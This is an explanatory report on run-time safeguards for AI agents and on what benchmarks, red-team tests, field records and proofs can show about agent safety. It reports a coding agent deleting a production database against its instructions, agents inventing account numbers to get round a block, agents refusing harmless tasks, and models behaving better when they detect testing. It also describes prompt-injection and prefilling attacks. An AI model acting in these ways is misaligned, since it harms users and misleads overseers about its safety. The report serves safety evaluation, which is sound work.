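# Task-specific robustness and general safety guarantees: what evidence about run-time safeguards for AI agents can show

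## Agents, safeguards and two kinds of safety claim

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a computer's command line. When asked to repair a program or pay an invoice, for example, the model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one until it finishes or stops to ask. A tool call is one action that an agent proposes to take through a tool. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customer traffic. Nearly half came from software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

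An inference-time safeguard is anything a developer adds while the agent runs, without retraining the model, to make harmful actions less likely. "Inference" means running a trained model. The safeguard may be a second model that reviews proposed actions, an extra round of reasoning, a program that checks fixed rules, or a prediction of an action's consequences. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, counting restricted permissions and human approval. Claude classified each call from its context, and it tended to overestimate how often a human was involved.

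Developers usually test a safeguard by running the agent on a set of tasks with and without it and counting the harmful outcomes. A lower count is an improvement on those tasks. The claim that the agent is safe is much larger and needs different evidence, but readers often take the lower count as proof of it.

Many safeguards contain a gate, the component that allows, blocks or changes a tool call before it takes effect. The gate often relies on a judge, a model that scores whether a proposed action breaks a rule. The judge can be wrong. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard, a family of small models that classify text, may rate the command `rm -rf /` (delete everything on this machine) as harmless or harmful depending on the words around it, because it does not account for the deletion being permanent.

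A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Neither rate means much alone, since a safeguard that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but leaves the agent useless. Even when a safeguard blocks the right actions, the agent may not complete its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with customer-service tasks in which a safeguard stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept inventing account numbers to get around the block.

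### Why an agent's mistakes can be permanent

An agent's error changes something outside the conversation, whereas a chatbot's error is a wrong statement that the reader can notice and discard. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible step also limits the corrections available at every later step.

According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes rental-management software, deleted the firm's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the incident record in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database,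 Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asked for them. Such an instruction is an inference-time safeguard that makes a destructive command less likely but cannot block one.

Railway eventually recovered the data from its own infrastructure, so whether the deletion was irreversible depends on which party has to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore defines reversibility relative to a party. An action is exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the party can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion fails the second condition for PocketOS, which needed Railway's help. An email to a customer fails the third, and restoring a backup would not change that.

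Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Irreversible actions make up a much smaller share of use than irreversible tools do of that catalogue. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its sampled calls to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

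### An assistant with three rules

An assistant that handles email and payments shows most of the difficulties in a small space. The example comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of what a gate can and cannot guarantee. The assistant acts for one user and has two tools, one that sends an email with a given text to a given recipient and one that transfers a given amount. Its owner sets three rules:

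1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never let the day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed cap.
3. After the user revokes access, send nothing further.

Ordinary code can check the cap and the revocation, whereas only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data.

The assistant can break these rules by mistake. For instance, a transfer request may time out after the money has already moved, so an assistant that simply tries again can pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines this fault. An attacker can also make the assistant break the rules. They might send a message that tells it to forward the customer list. This is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads in order to divert it from its user's task. The attack success rate is the share of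 attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

### What "safe" might mean

If the vendor calls this assistant safe, the claim may be that its average harm rate is at most r over tasks drawn from a task distribution D, the population of tasks and circumstances from which test cases or real uses come. If h(x) is 1 when the assistant causes harm on task x and 0 when it does not, this means that the mean of h over D is at most r. Task-specific robustness is a low measured rate of harm on a stated task distribution.

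The vendor might instead mean a universal claim that rule P is never broken for any input in set S. For the payment cap, S could be every possible sequence of transfer requests, including absurd and malicious ones. A single counterexample, however rare, refutes the claim.

A probabilistic certificate falls between these two kinds of claim. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property or risk bound holds under stated assumptions. A probabilistic certificate proves a bound such as "the chance of a violation in one episode is at most 5%". Like the average claim, it allows some failures, but it is backed by a theorem that connects the cases already seen to future ones. The theorem usually needs exchangeability, the assumption that test cases and future cases could be swapped without changing their joint probabilities.

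Safeguards that depend on a model's judgment cannot support the universal form by themselves. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains that these safeguards make a violation less likely, but some chance of one always remains because their outputs are probabilistic. Rules in code can support the universal form, but only for the specific property they enforce. A proof that the assistant never exceeds the cap holds in every case, but it does not rule out a small transfer to a fraudster.

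A universal claim therefore differs from a general safety guarantee, which is a claim that harm stays absent or below a bound across a far wider range of conditions than were tested. When a vendor uses the word "safe", buyers tend to take it as a general guarantee. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees even for an agent's whole plan on a task.

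### How 99.9% safety can coexist with certain failure

Take the rule about personal data, and suppose the judge recognises such data in English and never in Polish. Call A the set of tasks in which the assistant tries to send personal data, in Polish, to an unapproved recipient. The assistant fails on every task in A and on no others. If one task in a thousand in D belongs to A, the harm rate on D is

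0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001.

The vendor can truthfully report 99.9% safety on D, but the statement "the assistant never emails personal data to unapproved recipients" is still false, because the assistant fails on every task in A. A random sample of 1,000 tasks from D contains no task from A with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so more than a third of such tests would find no failures.

Now the firm opens an office in Warsaw, where one task in twenty belongs to A. The harm rate there is 5%, fifty times the measured figure, although the assistant has not changed. An attacker who discovers the gap can send only tasks from A and will succeed every time.

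Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, in general, a clean test on one distribution places no upper limit on the harm rate under another, because the failures may all lie in a region that the test almost never samples and real use almost always samples. A limit requires a further assumption that links the two distributions. A simple one is that no kind of task is more than w times as common in use as in the test distribution D, so the harm rate in use is at most w times the rate on D. For the Warsaw office, w is 50 and the limit is 50 × 0.1% = 5%, which is the rate the office suffers. For the attacker, w is 1,000, so the limit rises to 100% and the test result doesn't rule out any harm rate.

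The earlier step in the inference, from test items to D, is also uncertain because the items are only a sample from D. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy over the wider population of similar items. The second is more uncertain, since a different sample of items would have given a different score. A vendor who reports "99.9%" should state which of the two it is estimating.

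Averages have another weakness when harms differ in size. With h as defined above, a leaked phone number and a ruinous transfer each count as one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures and that safety research should bound the worst outcomes.

That argument is strong for ruinous transfers and much weaker for minor, frequent errors. A firm that wants to know how many misaddressed emails to expect next month needs an average, and a proof about a narrow rule would not help it. Kaur, too, defends benchmarks where harm is common, because a few hundred trials without a failure are substantial evidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a hundred tasks.

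### Two senses of "certified"

Ray uses "certified" in the mathematical sense, for a gate that enforces a rule when its inputs are correct or for a risk bound under explicit assumptions, and adds that neither amounts to "universal semantic safety". In commerce the word usually refers to certification, which ISO, the international standards organisation, defines as written assurance by an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. That assurance may rest on tests alone, and its meaning depends on the requirements. For example, an ISO 9001 certificate concerns a company's quality management system, not its products, as IAF and ISO explain in a joint notice.

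In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with annual audits and quarterly technical retests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. Zeltser also notes that the framework does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows are in scope. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. The underwriting company has a conflict of interest because it wrote the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Its founders reply that they would bear the losses on certified agents.

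The email and payments assistant could hold such a certification even if nothing has been proved about its rules. It could also have a payment cap that is proven to hold but that no outside body has examined. A buyer who reads "certified" should therefore ask for the assumptions of the proof or the scope of the audit, whichever applies.

### The seven parts of a complete claim

A safety result has meaning only relative to a specific claim and the assumptions behind it, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts it in discussing agents that act in physical settings. "Our safeguard makes the assistant safe" gives a tester almost nothing to check. A complete claim has seven parts, and for the assistant they might be these:

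1. System version: release 4.2, with its two tools and with the judge set to block at a score of 0.5.
2. Harm: an email containing personal data reaches an unapproved recipient.
3. Task distribution: requests from the firm's British customer-service staff between March and May 2026.
4. Adversary: none; nobody has planted instructions in what the assistant reads.
5. Horizon, the number of steps or tasks over which the claim is meant to hold: one task of at most 40 tool calls.
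6. Tolerated rate: 0.6% of tasks.
7. Confidence: 95%, meaning that the method used would set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests.

Put together, the claim reads:

> With 95% confidence, release 4.2 at a blocking score of 0.5 emails personal data to an unapproved recipient in at most 0.6% of tasks. This limit applies to tasks of up to 40 tool calls, with no attacker, on requests like those the firm's British customer-service staff made from March to May 2026.

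A test can support this claim, which is far more modest than the slogan. Kaur calculates that 520 independent trials without harm put the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm at 0.57%. A firm that gives the assistant 1,000 such tasks a day therefore has to allow for as many as six leaks a day. The claim doesn't cover the payment cap or revocation, and it stops applying at release 4.3 unless someone shows that the change makes no difference. It applies to next month's tasks only if they resemble the spring's.

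The definition of harm needs to distinguish attempts from completed harm. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents abstain when they should, a model attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account lacked funds. An evaluator who counts only money lost would record no harm, even though the agent would have sent the payment if the account had held enough money.

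### Matching evidence to claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a red-team test, people or programs search for failures and adapt each attempt to the last. Because such attempts are not independent, Kaur counts an expert's hundred successive probes as one trial. One reproduced failure shows that the system can fail in that way. A search that finds nothing is informative only if the same search would probably have found a failure in an unsafe system and none in a safe one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a problem for both kinds of test. If a model behaves better under test, a clean result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

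Field records avoid the artificial setting, but they have other limitations. Anthropic could examine customers' tool calls only one at a time and could not always tell a real action from an exercise. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reports that deployment evidence is rare in agent security research and that formal evidence is concentrated in a narrow part of the design space. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

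A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, but each piece has to match the claim it supports.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the claim still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Average: on tasks like these, the harm rate is at most r, at a stated confidence | The items represent the stated task distribution, and the agent behaves in use as it does under test |
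| Red-team test | After a failure: this system can fail in this way. After a clean search: these testers, with this budget, found no failure | For a clean search, evidence that the same search exposes unsafe systems and seldom succeeds against safe ones |
| Field record | Average: in this period and setting, this version caused harm at most at rate r | Someone would have noticed the harm; for any forecast, future use resembles past use |
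| Statistical certificate | Probabilistic: the chance of the stated harm in future cases is at most δ, averaged over those cases | Exchangeability, or whatever other assumption the theorem uses |
| Proof | Universal: for every input in S, the system never breaks rule P | The rule captures the harm that matters, and the running system matches the one in the proof |

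## How inference-time safeguards work and what their reported gains depend on

A benchmark supports claims about tasks similar to its own, and which tasks count as similar depends on the safeguard. Every safeguard computes something before an action takes effect. To do this, it may need a written rule, tuning examples, a capable base model (the model underneath the agent or the safeguard), or particular tools. Developers measure the gain with everything the safeguard needs in place, so the gain may shrink or disappear where something is missing.

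### Instructions and self-checks

The simplest safeguard is a paragraph of safety guidelines in the agent's prompt. A self-check adds a step in which the agent writes down the risks it sees before it acts. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had agents draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of cause and effect. Its chance nodes stand for circumstances outside the agent's control, such as what a message contains. Its decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and its utility nodes stand for outcomes that matter, such as finishing the task or protecting the user's privacy.

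The agent builds the diagram from the task and the list of available actions, and a program checks it for loops and disconnected parts. The diagram then goes into the prompt as text. Before each action, the agent has to find the node that matches its current stage and follow the arrows to reason about what might happen next. After each observation, it may correct or extend the diagram. Nothing blocks the agent from taking an action that its own diagram marks as harmful.

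On MobileSafetyBench, where the agent operates an emulated Android phone, a GPT-4o agent with the safeguard refused 80% of 35 high-risk tasks, compared with 26% under a prompt that asks the agent to list the risks first and adds guidelines on safe behaviour. On RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 test cases with risky code, the harmful code achieved its effect in 42% of cases with the safeguard, 54% with the benchmark's own safety prompt and 70% with a plain prompt.

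Hahm and colleagues also ran the tests with the diagram frozen after the first step. The refusal rate fell from 80.0% to 37.1% on the phone tasks, but only from 46.9% to 46.4% on the code tasks, where the danger is already visible in the request. In the phone tasks the danger often appears later, as when a user asks the agent to follow Brian's suggestion and Brian's messages turn out to contain a plan for a theft. Most of the gain on the phone tasks therefore depends on the base model detecting a danger partway through and recording it correctly.

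An attacker can interfere with that record. On ten prompt-injection tasks, the diagram raised the number of prevented attacks from one to seven with GPT-4o, but left it at three with Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes responded to injected instructions by adding wrong nodes to the diagram. The method also roughly triples the cost of each action.

These benchmarks count refusing a harmful task as safe, which favours any method that makes an agent more reluctant to act. On AgentHarm, another set of harmful and harmless tasks, the diagram also lowered performance on the harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues defend the agent's refusals of harmless tasks because these tasks imitate harmful ones (one involves buying distilled water on the dark web). Such refusals may still be a problem for a firm whose staff make unusual but legitimate requests.

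### A second model that criticises proposed actions

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 risky episodes. When they described an episode in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered correctly more than 98% of the time. When they showed the models the full record of the episode, the models answered correctly 60% to 88% of the time. When they placed the models in the episode as agents, just before the risky step, only 5% to 26% of the continuations were safe.

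A separate verifier exploits this difference, since a model that acts badly may still recognise the bad action when it reviews it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, which does not yet run.
2. An "abstractor" rewrites the episode so far as a short general description, because models recognise risks more reliably in that form.
3. The verifier, a separate call to the same base model, looks for risky tool calls that the user has not confirmed. It accepts the action or writes a criticism.
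4. After a criticism the agent proposes again, until the verifier accepts or the number of rounds runs out.

In one example, the agent was about to share financial data. Without the abstractor, the verifier flagged the date range, but with it, the verifier flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a deployed auto mode that uses a related design.

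Averaged over eight base models, the share of safe continuations was 14% for a plain agent, 45% with safety guidelines in the prompt and 69% with the verifier and abstractor. The guidelines are the fairer baseline because they add almost no overhead, and they account for more than half of the total improvement. Helpfulness scores were about the same with the verifier and abstractor as with the guidelines.

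Results depend heavily on the base model. The same design reached 79.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45.4% with Llama 3.1 70B, so a vendor who switches the verifier to a cheaper model cannot assume the old figure still applies.

The reported gains also depend on how the test was built. Tang and colleagues ran agents on 144 cases, collected 934 episodes and kept those that a model-based evaluator rated as risky, after removing duplicates and excluding some others by hand. Every test case therefore contains a danger that some agent had already failed to avoid. For this reason, the 14% does not estimate how often an agent without the verifier behaves safely in ordinary work, and the test provides little evidence about how often the verifier would interrupt harmless work. A language model also emulated the tools, and another scored the outcomes. If the emulator never produces some kind of harm,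 or the evaluator fails to recognise it, that harm is missing from the results both with and without the verifier.

### Search guided by a safety score

While a verifier judges one proposal at a time, a search generates many candidates and keeps those with the best scores. In the simplest search, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers and a scoring model picks the safest. A tree search also scores unfinished answers so it can drop bad ones early, but every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) needs its own call to the scoring model. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that these calls made two established tree searches less effective than best-of-N for the same amount of computation.

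Saffron-1 removes most of the calls to the scorer. Let s be the text so far and let a be a possible next token. An ordinary scorer R computes a single number, R(sa), for each candidate, so comparing K candidates takes K calls. Saffron-1's scorer M reads s once and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training pushes M(s)ₐ, the score for token a, towards R(sa). At each step, the search considers only tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeps the N continuations with the highest scores.

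Qiu and colleagues tested the method against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker forces the answer to open with a compliant phrase and lets the model continue. On Harmful HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time against an undefended Llama 3 8B, 58.2% against best-of-N and 40.9% against Saffron-1. On the 200 prompts of Ai2 Refusals, the figures were 66.0%, 28.5% and 17.5%. Using more computation to widen the search from one continuation to 64 reduced attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI from 82.7% to 33.6%.

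These results cover only chat answers of at most 32 tokens under one kind of attack, and no agent called a tool. A score for the email assistant would have to account for whether a recipient is on the approved list, which can't be determined from the email's wording.

The search also depends on the scorer's accuracy, because it looks for whatever scores highest, including text that the scorer overrates. Saffron-1's scorer imitates Llama Guard 3 1B, which belongs to a family of models whose ratings of a delete command can change with the words around it, according to *AgentTrust*. Qiu and colleagues prove that one part of the score never receives a training signal for tokens absent from the training data, such as some non-English ones, so the scores for those tokens are unreliable. They therefore forbid the search from using such tokens. This avoids the unreliable scores but could hamper an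 assistant that has to write in a language the training data lacked. The scorer also works only with language models that divide text into the same tokens. InferenceGuard, another method that steers generation, adds a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, but Saffron-1's evidence is entirely experimental.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Interest in this as a defence grew in January 2025, when OpenAI's announcement *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reported "initial evidence" that such models resist attacks better when they think for longer. In the paper of the same name, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

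Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, the model solved an arithmetic problem and was told to ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker inserted text to try to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions to output a fixed word. On such tasks, attack success often fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. This did not happen with requests to misuse the model, because an attacker could often find a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the policy.

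Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for safer responses: the model must be able to separate instructions from data, a specification of what is allowed must exist, the model must know that specification, and it must apply it correctly to each case. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps models apply a specification, but not that it helps with the other three conditions.

Later work supports that restriction. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models, varying the length of their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. Extra reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests,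 where the models had to rely on less definite standards.

Tang and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, continued safely in only 15.6% of the study's episodes when its prompt had no safety guidelines, about the same as the other models. With guidelines, it reached 69.2%, the largest improvement among the eight models. Reasoning seems to make safety guidelines more effective, but it doesn't work well in place of them.

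Longer reasoning can also create a new exposure. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of containing something harmful, such as a secret key, then the probability that L tokens contain at least one such item is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by checking the reasoning text instead of the final answer. One model's robustness to prompt injection fell from roughly 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They caution that a bad intermediate step does no harm by itself if nobody sees it and nothing acts on it. However, an agent that calls tools while it reasons can act on a bad step before it reaches a final answer.

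The base model's training also limits the benefit. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that make small changes to an image, which matter for agents that read screens. They point out that the attack success rate in OpenAI's image tests was 46%, and still 39% at the highest reasoning effort shown. They hypothesize that extra computation helps more when the model's training data already resemble the parts of the attacked input.

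To test it, they instructed three models to ignore any text in an image, then searched for small changes to the image that would make each model repeat an insult written there. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. For the model with extensive training against image attacks, the loss after 300 search steps was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. For the model with moderate training, the instruction made little difference. For the model with no such training, the instruction lowered the loss early in the search, and the attack succeeded.

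### Predicting consequences before acting

Some harms appear only several steps after the action that causes them, so a predictive safeguard uses a world model, which forecasts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such forecasts improve safety and, if so, why. For each proposed action, the world model's output indicated whether the action was risky, which rules it would break, and why.

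The experiments compared three settings. In the first, the agent acts without a forecast. In the advisory setting, the agent may consult the world model and may ignore its forecast. In the strictest setting, a gate checks every eligible action. It blocks risky actions and returns them with the forecast, and the agent must then submit a revised action for another check. By default, the same base model served as both agent and world model.

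HarnessAudit is a test environment made up of digital workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and subtracts penalties for breaking those limits, so a score of 85 does not mean that 15% of tasks ended in harm. Task completion is also scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

| Base model | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, advisory | Adherence, strict gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, strict gate |
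|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Advisory predictions lowered adherence by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and raised it by 0.6 for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Some of these differences may be noise, since Zhao and colleagues ran the Qwen agent without predictions in three comparisons, using the same setup, and its scores varied by two points (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8). The decline for Qwen is more convincing because it recurred, at 4.8 and 5.9 points, when two other models made the predictions.

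The strict gate raised adherence for all four models in these workflows, but its results were mixed in the other environment, IS-Bench, where agents do simulated household tasks. There, the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models, most of all for GLM, from 28.3% to 21.2%. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without prediction in the digital workflows, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

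In the advisory setting, agents in the digital workflows consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs, and after a consultation they changed the next action about nine times in ten. Yet the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. For example, one agent filed a compliance report after the world model returned a risk score of zero, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded an access violation.

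Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, using seven prediction models on recorded runs. The most important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the forecast flags. Several models' recall dropped sharply when they had to forecast beyond the current action, even where overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. One model's recall stayed comparatively stable.

Accuracy can hide this weakness because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and the world model flags 20 of them and nothing else, its accuracy is 97% but its recall is 40%. In the household tasks, the world model also had high accuracy but weak recall when it received general safety advice or rules from other tasks instead of the task's own rules. A vendor's tests with complete rules for each task therefore don't show what happens when a customer supplies a vague policy.

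### Gains that persist when the predictions are corrupted

In a predictive safeguard, the world model is supposed to predict a harm, and the agent is supposed to read the forecast and choose a safer action. If so, spoiling the forecast should remove the gain. Zhao and colleagues spoiled it in five ways under the strict gate: they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of about the same length, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole forecast.

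When unrelated text replaced the explanation, the Qwen agent's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's adherence also rose and its completion fell when the explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged. Both of Gemini's scores fell under the same three changes.

Only the full reversal changed the yes-or-no verdict that operates the gate. The other four changes show that Qwen and GLM could improve their safety scores without an informative explanation, but they do not show that the prediction was useless, because they left the verdict intact. The scores probably improved because a blocked agent that doesn't know what was wrong does less and so breaks fewer rules.

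Judged by adherence alone, the safeguard would look best when its forecasts were reversed. In that test, the gate stopped actions that the world model predicted would be harmless and admitted those it predicted would be risky. Qwen's adherence was 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but its completion was 13.7. Gemini scored 100 on adherence and 4.7 on completion.

An improved score therefore does not confirm that a safeguard works by predicting harm, because simply blocking actions can also raise the score. On new tasks, a gain from prediction should last wherever the world model can still predict the harm, whereas a gain from blocking lasts only where doing nothing is safe. Blocking fails when the agent must act to keep things safe, such as by revoking a stolen password.

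In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecast included advice to switch off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

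A tester can distinguish between the two accounts by keeping the gate but replacing its explanations with uninformative ones, and by reporting completion alongside safety. Another useful test is to give the agent better information. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result instead of a forecast. Gemini's adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4 with no loss of completion, so accurate information helped that model, but adherence did not improve for Qwen or GLM.

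### Safeguards that revise themselves

A safeguard can also learn from examples. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots in which a model writes small checks in code before each action, for example that the robot is not holding a knife, fork or hammer. These checks resemble the rules that people write by hand in special-purpose rule languages, but the model writes them during the task, using a memory of past cases that the system adds to as it works. The paper reports a 36.8% reduction in risk occurrence compared with leading baselines. However, the memory starts with examples from the training portion of SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of hazardous household tasks, and these would be the wrong examples for a robot in a workshop or a hospital.

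*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on revising the safeguard while the agent's own model stays fixed. The safeguard has two parts. One is a guard, a small model that labels events as safe or unsafe. The other is written material: a safety prompt, a memory, a set of procedures, permissions, and rules for acting on the guard's warnings. The system updates the written material after every task. It retrains the guard less often, on accumulated cases, with a larger penalty for passing an unsafe event than for flagging a safe one.

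With the safeguard, 14.0% of runs ended unsafely over a stream of 1,024 tasks from two benchmarks. The share was 24.1% for SHE, an earlier method that also revises its rules, and 28.4% for the same safeguard without revision. Task success was also higher, at 76% compared with 64% for SHE. More refusals alone would not produce both results. On 300 separate test tasks, with all updating switched off, 7.7% of runs ended unsafely, compared with 29.2% for SHE.

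That average combines two different results. In the 200 test tasks from Agent Security Bench, which contain attacks, revision reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised task success from 2% to 88%. In the 100 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which cover safety more generally, revision raised unsafe outcomes from 17% to 23%. Training the guard further on the whole stream only brought that figure back to 17%. Experience with one benchmark's attacks evidently helped the system handle more attacks from that benchmark, even in unfamiliar scenarios, but what it had learned about general safety did not transfer in the same way.

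Tests on other benchmarks add little support. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tasks, the revised safeguard, the unrevised version and the guard alone all had no unsafe outcomes. On AgentHarm, revision raised accuracy from 45.3% to 48.2%. Results also depended on the agent's base model. In the main stream's attack tasks, with updates only to the written material, task success was 79% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 34% with Qwen3.7-Flash.

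Revision also depends on feedback that a deployed agent may never receive. After each task, Cheng and colleagues' system used the benchmark's official scoring to determine whether the outcome was unsafe. A firm that uses the email assistant would learn of a leak only if somebody noticed and reported it, and the system would store unreported leaks in its memory as successes. Cheng and colleagues also measured the 7.7% figure after they had stopped the safeguard from changing. If the firm leaves revision switched on, its safeguard will differ from the tested one after the first update.

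## Working out how much a clean test result shows

Suppose a firm freezes the email assistant's safeguard, tests it and sees no harm. The true harm rate may still be above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible given this result.

### The upper bound after n clean tests

Let p be the chance that the assistant causes harm on a task drawn from the task distribution D. If n test tasks are independent, they all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Choose a small error probability a, such as 0.05, and find the rate u at which a clean result would have exactly that probability:

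(1 − u)ⁿ = a, so u = 1 − a^(1/n).

If the true rate were above u, the probability of a clean result would be below a. The tester can therefore report u as an upper limit at confidence 1 − a. For 300 tests at 95% confidence, u is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, which gives the shortcut u ≈ 3/n. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 clean trials comes from the same formula.

Whoever calculates the limit chooses the confidence level, which is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below u. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the same 300 tests would give a limit of 0.23%, so a buyer should ask which level the vendor used.

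The formula also assumes that the tester notices every harm. If the tester notices only 60% of harms, the 0.99% limit applies to the rate of noticed harm, and the limit on the true rate is 0.99% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%.

A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Repairing the fault and rerunning the same 300 tests does not lower it again, because the vendor designed the repair to pass them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. They argue that only a long clean run of the repaired version can restore confidence.

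### Repeated and related tests

Testers often run each scenario several times, since an agent may act differently on each attempt. Suppose the firm writes 60 scenarios, runs each five times and sees no harm. The limit is about 1.0% if the 300 runs are independent, but 4.9% if every repeat of a scenario must end the same way, because the firm then has only 60 independent tests. Testers of Claude Code's auto mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the limit there also depends on whether the repeats are independent.

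If the runs vary independently within each scenario, 1.0% is a valid upper limit on the average harm rate over those 60 scenarios. NIST distinguishes this kind of average, over a fixed set of benchmark items, from the average over the wider population. For new scenarios from D, the limit is between 1.0% and 4.9%, depending on how much the harm rate varies between scenarios.

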